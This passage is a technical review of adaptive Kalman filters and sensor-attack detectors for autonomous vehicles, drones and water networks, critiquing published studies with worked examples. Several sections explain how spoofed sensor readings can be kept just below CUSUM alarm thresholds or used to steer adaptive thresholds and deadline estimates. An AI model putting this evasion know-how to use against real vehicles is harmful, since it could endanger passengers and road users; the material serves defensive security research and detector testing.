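The filter's accuracy depends only on the ratio of Q to R. Multiplying both by 100 in the simulation left the error unchanged because the gain stayed the same. But the width of a gate depends on the actual sizes of Q and R, so the gate would have become ten times too wide, and an accuracy test without outliers wouldn't reveal this.

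### When small residuals hide a large error

Residuals can also be small when the position is badly wrong. Suppose reflections from a building shift every satellite fix two metres to the left for half a minute. The filter's estimate gradually shifts too, until its predictions are also about two metres off. The residuals then shrink because the predictions agree with the fixes.

Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues (2026), in *WRAP*, found this pattern in recordings from a robot that combined satellite and inertial positioning outdoors. About 94% of the squared error came from offsets that persisted over 30-second windows, and the rest came from scatter. When the filter used the noise level reported by the satellite receiver, the residuals were typically about a fifth of the size it predicted, while the true position errors were nearly three times as large as it predicted.

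Two established adaptive filters were less accurate than the unadapted filter, which had an error of 1.85 metres. One filter's error was 38.6% higher and the other's was 24.0% higher. Both treated the small residuals as evidence of accurate measurements and reduced their estimates of the standard deviation of the measurement noise to about a tenth of the value the receiver reported. Jang and colleagues had already limited how far these estimates could depart from the receiver's values, to stop the filters from diverging.

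In the one-dimensional example, cutting the standard deviation tenfold reduces R from 0.05 to 0.0005. Once P settles, the gate has narrowed from 0.59 to 0.27 metres, but the gain has risen to 97%, so one accepted measurement can still move the estimate by 0.26 metres. If a spoofing signal drifts slowly enough to stay within the gate, the estimate would now follow it almost completely.

To fix this, Jang and colleagues calculate the gain from the least favourable noise settings within a chosen distance of the estimated ones. This brought the two filters' errors down to 3.0% and 7.1% below the unadapted filter's. It can't remove the persistent offset, and it leaves the gate unchanged. A neural network that predicted the offset reduced the error by 16.1%, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same six recordings.

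### Estimating the noise without residuals

Versano and Klein also use neural networks, but they estimate noise from sensor measurements rather than residuals. One network estimates the inertial noise, and hence Q, from one second of acceleration and rotation readings. Another estimates R from one second of satellite positions. Versano and Klein trained both networks on simulated journeys with known noise, then averaged their estimates with fixed values, giving the estimates a weight of 50% for Q and 70% for R.

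They tested the networks in an unscented Kalman filter, a variant for curved or other nonlinear motion that passes a small set of sample points through the motion model. On four passenger-car drives of three to four kilometres in Hong Kong, the average position error was 3.79 metres with fixed settings, 3.48 metres with the residual-based method and 3.07 metres with the networks. On one drive, though, the residual-based method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 3.06 metres compared with 3.16 for the networks.

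Residual-based adaptation helped this car but harmed the robot. The car's filter adapted both Q and R, while the robot's filters adapted only the description of the measurement noise. The two studies also used different sensors and routes, so we can't tell whether the difference in what the filters adapted explains the opposite results.

Versano and Klein's design may have a security benefit that they did not test, because its two networks take separate inputs. An attacker would want to increase Q, since it sets the largest movement once P has settled. False satellite signals can change R but not Q, which depends only on the inertial readings, so the attacker would also have to disturb the inertial sensors, for example with sound waves. However, both networks learned from random noise centred on zero, so a steady false offset could still look like a set of accurate fixes.

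Adapting these settings is not yet routine. Autoware includes a package for modifying the stated uncertainty of its position inputs, but it is off by default, according to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware pose covariance modifier*.

### Better predictions allow tighter thresholds

Large residuals can occur without an attack. The 2026 survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* describes a test in which three phones combined satellite and inertial measurements in a Kalman filter. Strong spoofing reliably pushed the residuals above the alarm threshold on all three phones, but reflections and weak signals also raised the residuals. If a filter predicts poorly, engineers have to set the threshold high to avoid constant false alarms, which lets an attacker cause larger errors without triggering an alarm.

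In *AVMON* (2024), Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues therefore worked on the predictions first. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate settings, to find values of Q and R that suited the vehicle and its surroundings. They then trained a neural network to predict the remaining errors, such as those the filter makes in sharp turns. On a looping track, tuning cut the average prediction error from 1.77 to 1.06 metres, and the network cut it to 0.16. The largest error fell from 8.92 metres to 0.49.

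All this tuning and training happened before the drive, so AVMON is more an alternative to adapting Q and R at run time than an example of it. During the drive, it monitors how the residuals change and gives recent ones more weight.

In tests on a quadcopter, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 1%. SAVIOR, an earlier detector that also uses a Kalman filter, would have needed a false alarm rate of over 30% to match it. On a ground vehicle, AVMON detected false position offsets of less than a metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above five metres. Part of this advantage depends on the training data, and Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be less accurate in conditions missing from that data.

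They also tried attacks that kept the false readings just below the alarm threshold. These still pushed the vehicle off course, though less far than with SAVIOR at the same threshold. The researchers note that a tighter threshold only makes such an attack take longer. That could give another sensor or roadside equipment time to reveal the error.

### A threshold that learns from normal readings

AVMON uses a fixed alarm threshold, whereas *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that updates its threshold during the drive. A neural network uses the car's speed, its heading and the time between readings to predict how far the car should have moved. The detector subtracts this prediction from the GPS distance and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the difference. It raises an alarm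 when a new difference lies more than five standard deviations from the mean.

DBSCAN is a method for finding dense clusters in data, but this version keeps only one cluster and has no minimum number of points, so it amounts to the five-standard-deviation test. Only readings that pass the test update the mean and standard deviation, which stops a single large false reading from widening the band. A long series of false readings just inside the band can still poison these estimates.

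The researchers started the running averages with 120,000 clean samples, so each new reading has very little influence. If the noise suddenly doubled, the band would need about 86,000 readings to make up half the difference, which would take nearly two and a half hours at ten comparisons a second. So on most journeys, the band would hardly differ from a fixed one.

The system also has a fixed limit of 1.79 metres, the largest difference in the clean data. To test the adaptive band, Mohammadi and colleagues altered recorded GPS positions in 101 steps of 1.41 metres. Each step was under the fixed limit, but together they shifted the car's apparent position by about 141 metres. They report an accuracy of 98.4% over 25 such attacks. Since the band adapts so slowly, it probably caught these steps mainly because it started narrower than 1.79 metres, so a lower fixed limit might have worked as well.

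The 98.4% accuracy figure is doubtful. The paper also reports that the detector caught 100% of the false readings and correctly passed 99.18% of the normal ones. Overall accuracy has to lie between those two rates, but 98.4% is below both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

If the 99.18% figure is right, 0.82% of normal readings raised an alarm. At ten comparisons a second, that is about 300 alarms an hour, though many of them may belong to the same event. With normally distributed errors, a threshold of five standard deviations would produce about one false alarm every two days. Either large errors are much more common than the normal distribution predicts, or the attacks disturbed some of the readings counted as normal.

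The simulated attacks did not respond to the detector. Their steps stayed below the fixed limit but were not sized to fit within the adaptive band. An attacker who knew the band's width could use smaller steps.

### A model that learns more slowly as residuals grow

Another design adapts the prediction model and leaves the alarm thresholds fixed. In Bian, Farsi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Intrusion Detection in Vehicles*, a small neural network predicts the car's acceleration 50 milliseconds ahead from its controls and current motion. An unscented Kalman filter uses the prediction, so engineers don't need to measure the car's weight, tyre condition and other properties in advance. The network keeps learning during the drive at a rate of

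1 / (1 + e^(s × r)),

where r is the size of the residual and s is a constant that the designers choose. The rate is 0.5 when the residual is zero. When s × r reaches 3 it falls to about 0.05, so the network learns very little from readings that fit its predictions badly. Mohammadi and colleagues' detector stops learning abruptly at the edge of its band, whereas this one slows down gradually.

Bian and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator against denial-of-service attacks, which repeatedly blocked a control or sensor signal and replaced it with zero. For attacks on the controls, the system raised an alarm in 93.58% of attacked moments and 18.48% of normal ones, compared with 42.88% and 36.41% for an ordinary Kalman filter. The F1 score was 0.883 for the new system and 0.478 for the ordinary filter.

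The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage. The researchers tried thresholds from 10 to 25, and the ordinary filter scored best at 10, so it might have done better at a lower threshold. A false alarm rate of 18.48% would also be far too high for any response that disturbs the driving.

The alarm rule could miss slower attacks because it requires both a large sum of recent residuals and a large spread among them. A signal that switches on and off produces both, but a steady false offset produces a large sum with little spread and might never raise an alarm. An offset that started small and grew slowly would also keep the learning rate high, so the network could learn to treat the false readings as normal driving.

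## Accepting more false alarms when danger is near

None of the attack detectors described so far accounts for how close the vehicle is to a crash. Suppose someone falsifies a car's speed reading so that the car accelerates. If the vehicle ahead is 200 metres away, the detector can gather evidence for several seconds before the error becomes dangerous. At 20 metres, it may have less than a second. The detection deadline is the time by which the detector must detect the attack for the car to stay safe.

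A detector that adapts to this deadline waits for more evidence when the deadline is far off, which keeps false alarms down. When danger is near, it raises the alarm on less evidence, so it gives more false alarms.

### How CUSUM trades speed for quiet

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a common way to gather such evidence. At each step t, it updates a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b).

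The detector keeps a running total, to which it adds the size of the residual, r, and from which it subtracts a fixed drift allowance, b. The total never falls below zero. When it exceeds τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

Suppose an attack makes every residual 1.0, τ is 3, and there are 20 steps a second. With b = 0.2, the total grows by 0.8 a step and passes 3 at the fourth step, after 0.2 seconds. With b = 0.8, it grows by 0.2 a step and passes 3 at the sixteenth, after 0.8 seconds.

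A detector with a larger b also misses weaker attacks completely. If every residual is 0.7, the detector with b = 0.2 raises an alarm after seven steps, but the one with b = 0.8 never does, because its total stays at zero.

A larger b reduces false alarms. If normal residuals vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average size is about 0.4. With b = 0.2, the total climbs even when nothing is wrong, and the detector raises a false alarm more than once a second. With b = 0.8, the total mostly stays near zero.

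### Thresholds that follow the possible damage

Matching a detector's sensitivity to the danger is an older idea than the work on vehicles. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, applied it to a water network, where false sensor readings do the most harm when demand is high. They assume that the attacker knows every threshold in advance and attacks at the hour that will do the most damage. The defender's loss is the damage done before detection, plus penalties for checking false alarms and for each change of threshold.

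Over one simulated day, the best fixed threshold took six hours to detect an attack and gave a loss of 181.9. The best varying threshold allowed a detection delay of 23 hours for the first 11 hours, cut it to one hour as demand peaked, and then raised it to three. This lowered the loss to 138.9 and the damage from the worst attack from 99 to 39. If each change of threshold added 45 or more to the loss, a fixed threshold was best.

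A follow-up, Ghafouri (2019), used six weeks of real water quality readings and a CUSUM detector whose threshold τ ranged from 0.4 to 16.4 over the day. Its loss was 187.7, against 222.5 for the best fixed threshold. The study also compared attacks with random faults. An attacker chooses the most damaging moment, so the detector can be less sensitive at other times, whereas a fault can happen at any moment. Thresholds designed for a mixture of faults and attacks did much worse when only attacks occurred, but thresholds designed for attacks alone did almost as well on the mixture, because a fault at a quiet hour does little damage.

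Water demand follows a daily pattern, so engineers can calculate these thresholds in advance. But a car has to estimate its deadline as it drives because danger on the road changes from second to second.

### Choosing the drift allowance from the deadline

Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector for cars that accepts more false alarms when danger is near. A neural network learns how related readings, such as wheel speed and engine speed, vary together, and predicts each one. CUSUM then adds up the residuals, which are the differences between the predicted and actual readings. The detector keeps τ fixed during the drive and changes b.

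To estimate the deadline, Akowuah and Kong first find the fastest rise and fall in each sensor's readings during recorded driving. The car then projects its current readings forward at those rates, and the deadline is the earliest time any of them could become unsafe. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h, speeds above 130 km/h are unsafe, and the fastest recorded rise is 10 km/h per second, the deadline is three seconds. The paper's formula multiplies the current reading by the projected rise, which would put this car at 1,100 km/h after one second. Akowuah and Kong presumably meant to add the two.

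The car then looks up the detection delay for each value of b in a table prepared before the drive. A larger b causes fewer false alarms, so the best choice is the largest value whose delay meets the deadline.

Akowuah and Kong tested the detector on about 2.5 hours of driving recorded in one passenger car at 20 samples a second. The recordings contained no attacks, so they altered the data to simulate six kinds of attack, each lasting ten seconds. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The table shows the detection delays in seconds.

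| Simulated attack | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds a fixed amount to the reading | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| 2. Replaces the reading with a fixed value | 1.31 | 1.98 | 3.13 |
| 3. Changes the reading gradually | 1.57 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| 4. Alternates true and false readings | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| 5. Delays the data by ten seconds | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| 6. Replays old data | 0.42 | 2.24 | 4.63 |

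These figures come from the paper's table, which doesn't match its text for Attack 3. At b = 0.8, the delay is 1.8 seconds in the text but 2.56 seconds in the table. According to the text, any b up to 0.25 also meets a one-second deadline, but the table lists a delay of 1.57 seconds at b = 0.2.

The large differences between attacks make the lookup table harder to use. A car doesn't know which attack it faces, so it has to plan for the one that takes longest to detect. In the paper's full results, b can be 0.8 for a deadline of five seconds, 0.6 for three seconds, and 0.5 for two and a half seconds. For a deadline of two seconds, none of the listed values detects all six attacks in time.

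Akowuah and Kong also compared their detector with one that checks the residuals only at the end of a fixed time window. With a deadline of five seconds, their detector raised the alarm in time for all six attacks, while the fixed-window detector was late for all six. However, every delay in the table is under five seconds, so CUSUM with b fixed at 0.8 would have met the deadline too. The test shows that CUSUM was faster than the fixed-window detector, but it provides little evidence about whether adapting b helps.

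That value depends on how many false alarms a larger b prevents. Akowuah and Kong report that the false alarm rate was very high at b = 0 and fell sharply once b rose above zero. Their detector missed no attacks with b between 0.2 and 0.8. If most of the drop in false alarms comes before b reaches 0.2, a car could keep b at 0.2 for the whole drive and lose little.

### Shortening the window as the deadline approaches

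Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also left τ fixed. Their detector raises an alarm when the average residual over a window of the last w steps exceeds τ, and adapts w to the deadline.

They calculate the deadline from the system's equations of motion:

1. The software starts from the most recent state that it trusts, one that has just left the window without causing an alarm.
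2. It works out every state the system could reach in the next step, given the limits of its controls and a bounded error in the model. To save time, it encloses these states in a box, which may include some unreachable states but leaves out no reachable ones.
3. It repeats this for later steps until the box touches an unsafe state or the search reaches a maximum length.
4. The last step before contact is the deadline, and w is set to that number of steps.

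Suppose a car is one metre from the edge of its lane and can move sideways by at most 15 centimetres a step. The box first crosses the edge at the seventh step, so the deadline is six steps.

When the deadline gets shorter, the window shrinks, and some older readings would drop out before the detector had tested them at the new length. The detector therefore tests them first. If the window shrinks from 40 steps to 10, it runs the ten-step test at 31 earlier moments before it tests the current one. This isn't necessary when the window grows, because no readings drop out.

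Shorter windows cause more false alarms because τ stays the same while the average becomes noisier. If the noise is independent from step to step and roughly normal, the standard deviation of a 10-step average is twice that of a 40-step average. A value of τ that is four standard deviations above the normal level with a 40-step window is therefore only two above it with a 10-step window, and the false alarm rate rises from about one test in 32,000 to one in 44.

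Very long windows can miss attacks instead. In a simulated aircraft, a 35-step window missed none of 100 attacks lasting 15 steps each, and a 40-step window missed three. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 steps as the maximum for that system.

### What the shorter window achieved

Zhang and colleagues simulated five systems: an aircraft's pitch, a turning vehicle, an electrical circuit, a motor and a quadcopter. They attacked each system by falsifying its readings (a bias attack), delaying them or replaying old ones, and ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. In the table, a run is "noisy" if its false alarm rate exceeded 10%. The last row gives the totals for all combinations.

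| Test | Missed deadlines, fixed window | Missed deadlines, adaptive | Noisy runs, fixed window | Noisy runs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle, bias | 34 | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| Turning vehicle, delay | 100 | 76 | 0 | 13 |
| Turning vehicle, replay | 36 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| All 1,500 runs | 1,132 | 96 | 224 | 478 |

The adaptive window missed far fewer deadlines, but more than twice as many runs were noisy. The 10% limit is also generous. The turning vehicle's detector ran 50 times a second, so a run could average nearly five false alarms a second without counting as noisy.

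For the turning vehicle under a bias attack, shortening the window near danger met 34 more deadlines but produced 66 more noisy runs, or about two for each extra deadline met. The tradeoff would be worse in real driving, because every simulated run included an attack and almost all real drives include none. On drives without an attack, the shorter window would still cause false alarms whenever the vehicle came close to danger, which is when needless hard braking could do the most harm.

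Under the delay attack, the adaptive window still missed 76 of 100 deadlines. Zhang and colleagues say that some attacks aren't detected in time because they barely affect the system, and give the motor as an example. If that also explains the 76 misses, they may have been harmless, but the paper doesn't report how many of those vehicles reached an unsafe state.

The comparison also leaves out a short fixed window, which might have met just as many deadlines. The difference in false alarms between that window and the adaptive one would show the benefit of adapting.

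Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on a scaled-down car travelling at 4 m/s, with speeds from 2 to 10 m/s defined as safe. Their attack added 2.5 m/s to the measured speed, which made the controller slow the car. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack began, while a detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised one only after the car had left the safe range.

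Their model of the car helps explain the difference. The first false reading is 2.5 m/s higher than predicted, but the next prediction starts from that false reading, so later residuals are only about 0.4 m/s. A one-step window catches the initial jump because it exceeds the threshold, which is equivalent to 1.4 m/s, but the average over 30 steps stays below 0.5 m/s. By this calculation the longer window should never have raised an alarm, so its late alarm probably came from behaviour the model doesn't capture. If an attacker increased the false speed gradually, there would be no jump for the short window to catch.

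### Forecasting the deadline from recent readings

Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong (2023), in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, combined an adaptive window with a deadline based on data. They used the same driving recordings as the 2021 study but forecast the readings with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends recent patterns. The deadline is when the forecast first becomes unsafe.

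In their example, an attack began at 10 seconds and the deadline was at 16 seconds. The fixed-window detector always raised its alarm at 17.5 seconds, while shorter windows let the new detector raise one before the deadline.

A forecast describes what the car will probably do, whereas the two earlier methods look for the worst it could do. If an attack pushes the car towards danger faster than recent readings suggest, the forecast will set the deadline too late. Akowuah and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong deadline can mislead the detector. They suggest that the prediction model could keep learning during the drive, but warn that it might then learn from false signals. Bian and colleagues' network carries the same risk.

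### Leaving enough time to recover

An alarm just before the deadline may still come too late if the vehicle needs time to get back to safety. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore adapt τ itself in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. At each step, their detector looks for the highest τ that would still let the system recover at each of the next three steps.

A higher threshold τ lets an attacker hide a larger error, which widens the range of states the system could actually be in. The software checks whether the controls could bring the system back to its target from every state in that range without passing through an unsafe one. If not, it lowers τ to narrow the range.

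Xu and colleagues also address a weakness in the 2022 method, which treats old readings as reliable once they have left the window, even though a stealthy attack could already have falsified them. Their software instead recalculates a trustworthy past state every few steps, on the assumption that the attacker has tampered with as few sensors as possible. In their simulations, this took 12 to 24 milliseconds and the other calculations took less than five, so the detector could keep up with steps of 40 milliseconds.

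Xu and colleagues simulated a line of four vehicles, a car keeping to its lane and an aircraft's pitch, each under bias, delay and replay attacks. They ran each combination 100 times, and their detector always left enough time to recover. Depending on the combination, a fixed-window detector failed to do so in 59 to 95 runs and a CUSUM detector in 37 to 77. The new detector also had the lowest false alarm rate in seven of the nine combinations, all except the aircraft under bias and delay attacks. They didn't report a direct comparison with the adaptive window from 2022.

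Even the lower false alarm rates in the lane-keeping tests, 6.8% to 8.3%, amount to about two false alarms a second. Each one would switch the car to a recovery controller, which Xu and colleagues say drives worse than the normal one.

Noise increases the number of false alarms. In the simulation of four vehicles, the false alarm rate rose from 0% at the lowest noise level to 18.1% when the noise was four times as strong, and to 53.1% when the range of acceptable gaps between vehicles was also narrowed. Unlike CFAR, this detector lowers its threshold as noise grows, because noise makes recovery harder. The stronger noise is therefore more likely to exceed the threshold and cause a false alarm.

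The researchers also ran a small four-wheeled car around a circular track at 0.3 m/s and falsified its motion sensor readings. With their detector, the car returned to the middle of the track. With a fixed-window detector, the alarm came while the car was still on the track, but too late to stop it from hitting an obstacle.

Fanxin Kong is an author of all four of these studies, which date from 2021 onwards. The later ones test new detectors instead of repeating the earlier experiments, and the approach still needs an independent test. CySER's September 2025 talk, *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks*, still listed detection guided by recovery as a future direction.

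### When no setting is both fast and quiet enough

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) studies the same trade-off without estimating a deadline. Its detector tests only two steps at a time so that it can react quickly. The paper argues that in its test a much longer window would react slowly and need a higher threshold, because the measured quantity would vary more. The detector would then miss some attacks that do harm immediately. This supports using a short window near danger.

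*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead designs the detector to limit how far a stealthy attack can push the system while keeping the false alarm rate below a set level. The limit on the attack therefore doesn't depend on an alarm arriving in time, which matters most for attacks that never trigger one.

*OT-DETECT* (2026) calculates how long a cumulative detector needs. To keep the chance of missing an attack at or below δ, it is enough to allow d steps after the attack begins, where

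d ≥ (θh + ln(1/δ)) / c.

Here h is the alarm threshold, θ is a positive constant from the proof, and c is larger for attacks that show up more strongly in the detector's score. Raising h reduces false alarms but makes d longer. Suppose θh is 3 and the acceptable chance of a miss is 1%. If c is 0.5, the detector needs 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 20 steps a second. For a weaker attack with c = 0.1, it needs 77 steps, or almost four seconds.

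If the deadline is only two seconds, the formula can't guarantee that the detector will catch the weaker attack in time at that threshold. Even a threshold of zero would leave 47 steps, or more than two seconds. The vehicle would have to extend the deadline by slowing down or leaving a larger gap.

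## Testing against an attacker who knows how the system adapts

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far by adding an error to a reading, delaying it or replaying an old one, without tailoring the attack to the defence. Someone who wants to cause a crash can study the defence first and, if it adapts, try to steer the adaptation. A fixed threshold can't be steered this way, so an adaptive rule needs a harder test.

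### A test in four steps

1. Find the best fixed threshold, then set it and the adaptive rule to the same false alarm rate on drives without attacks.
2. Give the attacker the update rule, its settings and its current state, such as the running total in a CUSUM detector.
3. Let the attacker plan the whole sequence of false measurements instead of choosing them one at a time.
4. Measure the largest error the attacker can cause without an alarm, and then what happens to the vehicle.

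The false alarm rates should match in dangerous moments as well as on average. A rule that becomes more sensitive near danger concentrates its false alarms there, and they would barely change the average over a long, quiet drive.

Engineers can't rely on keeping the rule secret. *Drift with Devil* points out that an attacker could buy the same model of car, or book rides in a robotaxi, and experiment on it. If the defence uses random numbers, the test should assume the attacker knows how it draws them but not which numbers come up.

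Planning the whole sequence matters because an attacker may do the most damage overall by accepting less at first. For example, several seconds of harmless false readings might loosen the threshold enough to let a harmful one through. A search that picks the most damaging reading at every step would miss this plan.

Testing a drone only against attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection can make its defences look almost perfect. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, published in November 2026, Panda simulated a drone that navigates by satellite positions and motion sensors. When the false position swung back and forth in a regular wave, a neural network monitoring the drone raised an alarm in about 100% of flights. Panda then used an optimiser to find attacks that did the most harm with the least chance of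 detection, and alarms fell to between 10% and 15% of flights. Mission success dropped from about 98% to between 28% and 29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to between 70% and 72%.

### Hiding below the threshold

The simplest plan is to keep every false reading just small enough to avoid an alarm. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, give the worst attack of this kind that a CUSUM detector will miss. The attacker knows the threshold τ, the drift allowance b, the running total S and the reading the detector expects, and replaces the true reading with one that differs from the expected reading by

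τ + b − S.

This brings the total exactly to τ, so there is no alarm. If τ is 3, b is 0.2 and the total starts at zero, the first false reading can be off by 3.2. The total then stays at 3, and every later false reading can be off by 0.2.

Over n steps, starting from a total of zero, the undetected residuals can add up to at most

τ + n × b.

This limit applies to any sequence of false readings, because each step adds the whole residual to the total and subtracts at most b. The table gives the limit for ten seconds at 20 steps a second.

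| τ | b | Largest undetected sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 43 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 103 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 163 |
| 3 | 0.8 for eight seconds, then 0.2 | 139 |

Doubling τ gives the attacker only 3 more in total, while raising b from 0.2 to 0.8 gives 120 more, because b is added at every step and τ only once. Akowuah and Kong's detector keeps τ fixed and raises b when danger is far away, so it relaxes the setting that helps a patient attacker most.

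The last row models a detector that becomes strict as danger approaches. It lets through more over the full ten seconds than a detector with b fixed at 0.5, but at most 11 in the last two seconds, compared with 23 for the fixed detector. These figures assume that the attacker saves the 3 that τ allows for the end.

Which detector is safer depends on whether early errors last. A false shift in the vehicle's estimated position remains until another sensor corrects it, so an attacker could build up the shift while the detector's threshold is loose. A brief error in a speed reading may have no effect if the road ahead is empty for 200 metres. The test therefore has to measure how the attack affects the vehicle's movement. A fair comparison also requires both detectors to have the same false alarm rate.

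*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) proves a similar result for a system that directs vehicles through a junction. The system uses a vehicle's last reported position and commanded speed to calculate the range of positions the vehicle could have reached. A false position goes undetected if and only if it lies within τ + b − S of that range.

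Suppose the vehicle should have advanced between 1.0 and 1.4 metres. If τ is 0.5, b is 0.1 and the total is zero, any reported advance from 0.4 to 2.0 metres passes. That range is four times as wide as the range of advances the vehicle could really have made. Lowering τ and b narrows it but causes more false alarms. Even with both at zero, the attacker could still report any advance between 1.0 and 1.4 metres undetected, because disturbances make the true position uncertain.

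In addition to using an alarm, Ghafouri and Koutsoukos's system works out every position consistent with an undetected attack and permits only movements that would be safe for all of them. A higher threshold makes this set of positions larger, so the system must restrict traffic more. The method assumes that the vehicle's first reported position is correct and that an attack lasts no longer than a vehicle takes to cross.

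Better predictions allow a lower threshold and also limit hidden attacks. Quinonez and colleagues tested this on a drone by comparing two detectors. SAVIOR predicts the drone's motion with detailed physical equations and uses CUSUM. The other, an earlier detector, used a simpler model and added up errors over three-second windows. SAVIOR detected nearly all ordinary attacks on the drone's rotation sensor with a false alarm rate below 2%. The earlier detector caught almost as many, but with a false alarm rate of about 40%.

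The researchers then attacked each detector with false readings designed to stay just below its threshold. When they falsified the altitude for 20 seconds, the drone with the earlier detector crashed, while the one with SAVIOR changed height slightly and recovered when the attack ended. The researchers tested these hidden attacks only on the drone, although they also built SAVIOR into a small car.

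The usual graph of detection rate against false alarm rate can't compare detectors under this kind of attack, because the attack is designed to keep the detection rate at zero. Quinonez and colleagues instead plotted the largest deviation an undetected attack caused in 35 seconds against the average time between false alarms. SAVIOR allowed much smaller deviations than the earlier detector. Engineers could use the same graph to compare an adaptive threshold with fixed ones, and adaptation would be worthwhile only where its curve was lower.

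In simulation, strong gusts pushed the drone away from its predicted motion and caused false alarms in SAVIOR. Quinonez and colleagues removed them by adding a wind sensor and including its measurements in the prediction. Many engineers would instead raise the threshold in windy conditions, which would also have stopped the false alarms but let an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without being detected. With the added sensor, an attacker might try to deceive that sensor too, but would have to falsify two sensors consistently.

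### Deceiving the estimate of danger

An attacker who can't get a large error past a strict detector might try to make it less strict. Akowuah and Kong's car estimates its detection deadline by projecting its current readings forward, and those readings may be false. The researchers didn't test this attack, so this is an inference from their design.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 100 km/h had three seconds before it could exceed the safe limit of 130 km/h. If an attacker makes the car's speed appear to be 80 km/h, the calculated deadline becomes five seconds, and the detector raises b from 0.6 to 0.8. In the published tests, the slowest detection at b = 0.8 took 4.63 seconds, more than 1.5 seconds after the true deadline. A cruise controller that receives the false speed will also accelerate the car during this time.

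The hardest step for the attacker is lowering the reading to 80 km/h without triggering an alarm. A sudden drop would produce a large residual, so the attacker would have to lower the reading gradually. Each increase in b would then allow a larger error in the next step. But the prediction also uses related readings, such as engine speed, which would still indicate the true speed. Akowuah and Kong accept that an attack below the threshold might succeed but consider it difficult for this reason.

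Their design also uses the shortest deadline set by any sensor, which is a safeguard they don't discuss. Falsifying one wheel's speed won't lengthen the overall deadline if the other three wheels still give three seconds. The attacker has to change every reading that would otherwise set a short deadline.

Shortening the deadline is much easier than lengthening it, because one false reading near its unsafe limit is enough. The detector would then lower b and raise more false alarms. An attacker could use these to trigger needless emergency responses or teach the vehicle's operators to ignore the alarm. A test should therefore include attempts to both shorten and lengthen the deadline.

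The 2022 detector from Zhang and colleagues is harder to deceive quickly, because a new false reading can't affect the deadline until it has passed through the detection window. At 50 steps a second, the delay is 0.8 seconds with a 40-step window but only 0.2 seconds with a 10-step one. False readings can therefore influence the deadline sooner when the detector has already shortened the window in response to apparent danger.

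An error that stays below the threshold will still get through eventually, and Zhang and colleagues' simple attacks don't show how much an attacker could gain this way. A direct test would give an attacker several seconds to try to lengthen the deadline before trying to make the vehicle unsafe. Running the same attacker against a fixed window with an equal false alarm rate would show whether the adaptation itself had created a new way to attack the vehicle.

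### When a filter rejects the honest sensor

The best evidence that attackers can exploit a system's own uncertainty comes from position filters. In 2020 *Drift with Devil* introduced FusionRipper, an attack on the filter in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The filter combined satellite positioning with motion sensors and lidar scans matched to a stored map, and was normally accurate to about five centimetres. The attacker controlled only the satellite positioning data, so the lidar should have corrected any false shift.

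The researchers first looked for the largest sideways error that ten seconds of false satellite-positioning data could cause. An error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road, and about 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. In artificial data without noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 metres, so a test on clean data alone would have suggested that the filter was secure. In a four-minute recording of a real drive, however, the error exceeded two metres in 14% of the ten-second windows.

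In the windows with large errors, each false satellite position that the filter accepted moved its estimate farther from the position measured by the lidar, until the two disagreed so much that the gate rejected the lidar. The lidar was still right, but it could no longer correct the estimate, and the error grew exponentially.

The researchers identified four conditions that could affect the attack and compared windows with and without a takeover. The odds of a takeover were about 21 times as high if the filter's own estimate was highly uncertain when the error began to grow, and about 12 times as high if the lidar's position was highly uncertain. Disagreement between the filter and the lidar had a weaker association with takeovers, and the motion sensor readings had no statistically significant effect.

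An uncertain lidar is very useful to someone who falsifies satellite positions, because the filter then gives less weight to the lidar measurements that would correct the error. Suppose the filter's variance, P, is 0.04 and the lidar's noise variance, R, is 0.01. The gain is then 0.8, so each lidar measurement removes 80% of the error. If heavy rain raises R to 0.2, the gain falls to 0.17. Apollo's lidar supplied five positions between satellite fixes. If P stayed the same, those five measurements would leave 0.03% of a false shift in clear weather and 40% in the rain.

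Raising R for a sensor protects the vehicle if that sensor is under attack. If another sensor is under attack, raising R for the unaffected one weakens its corrections. For example, giving the lidar less weight in rain may be correct, but it still makes the filter's estimate easier to corrupt through the satellite signal. Engineers therefore have to test an attack on each sensor while every other sensor's settings adapt normally.

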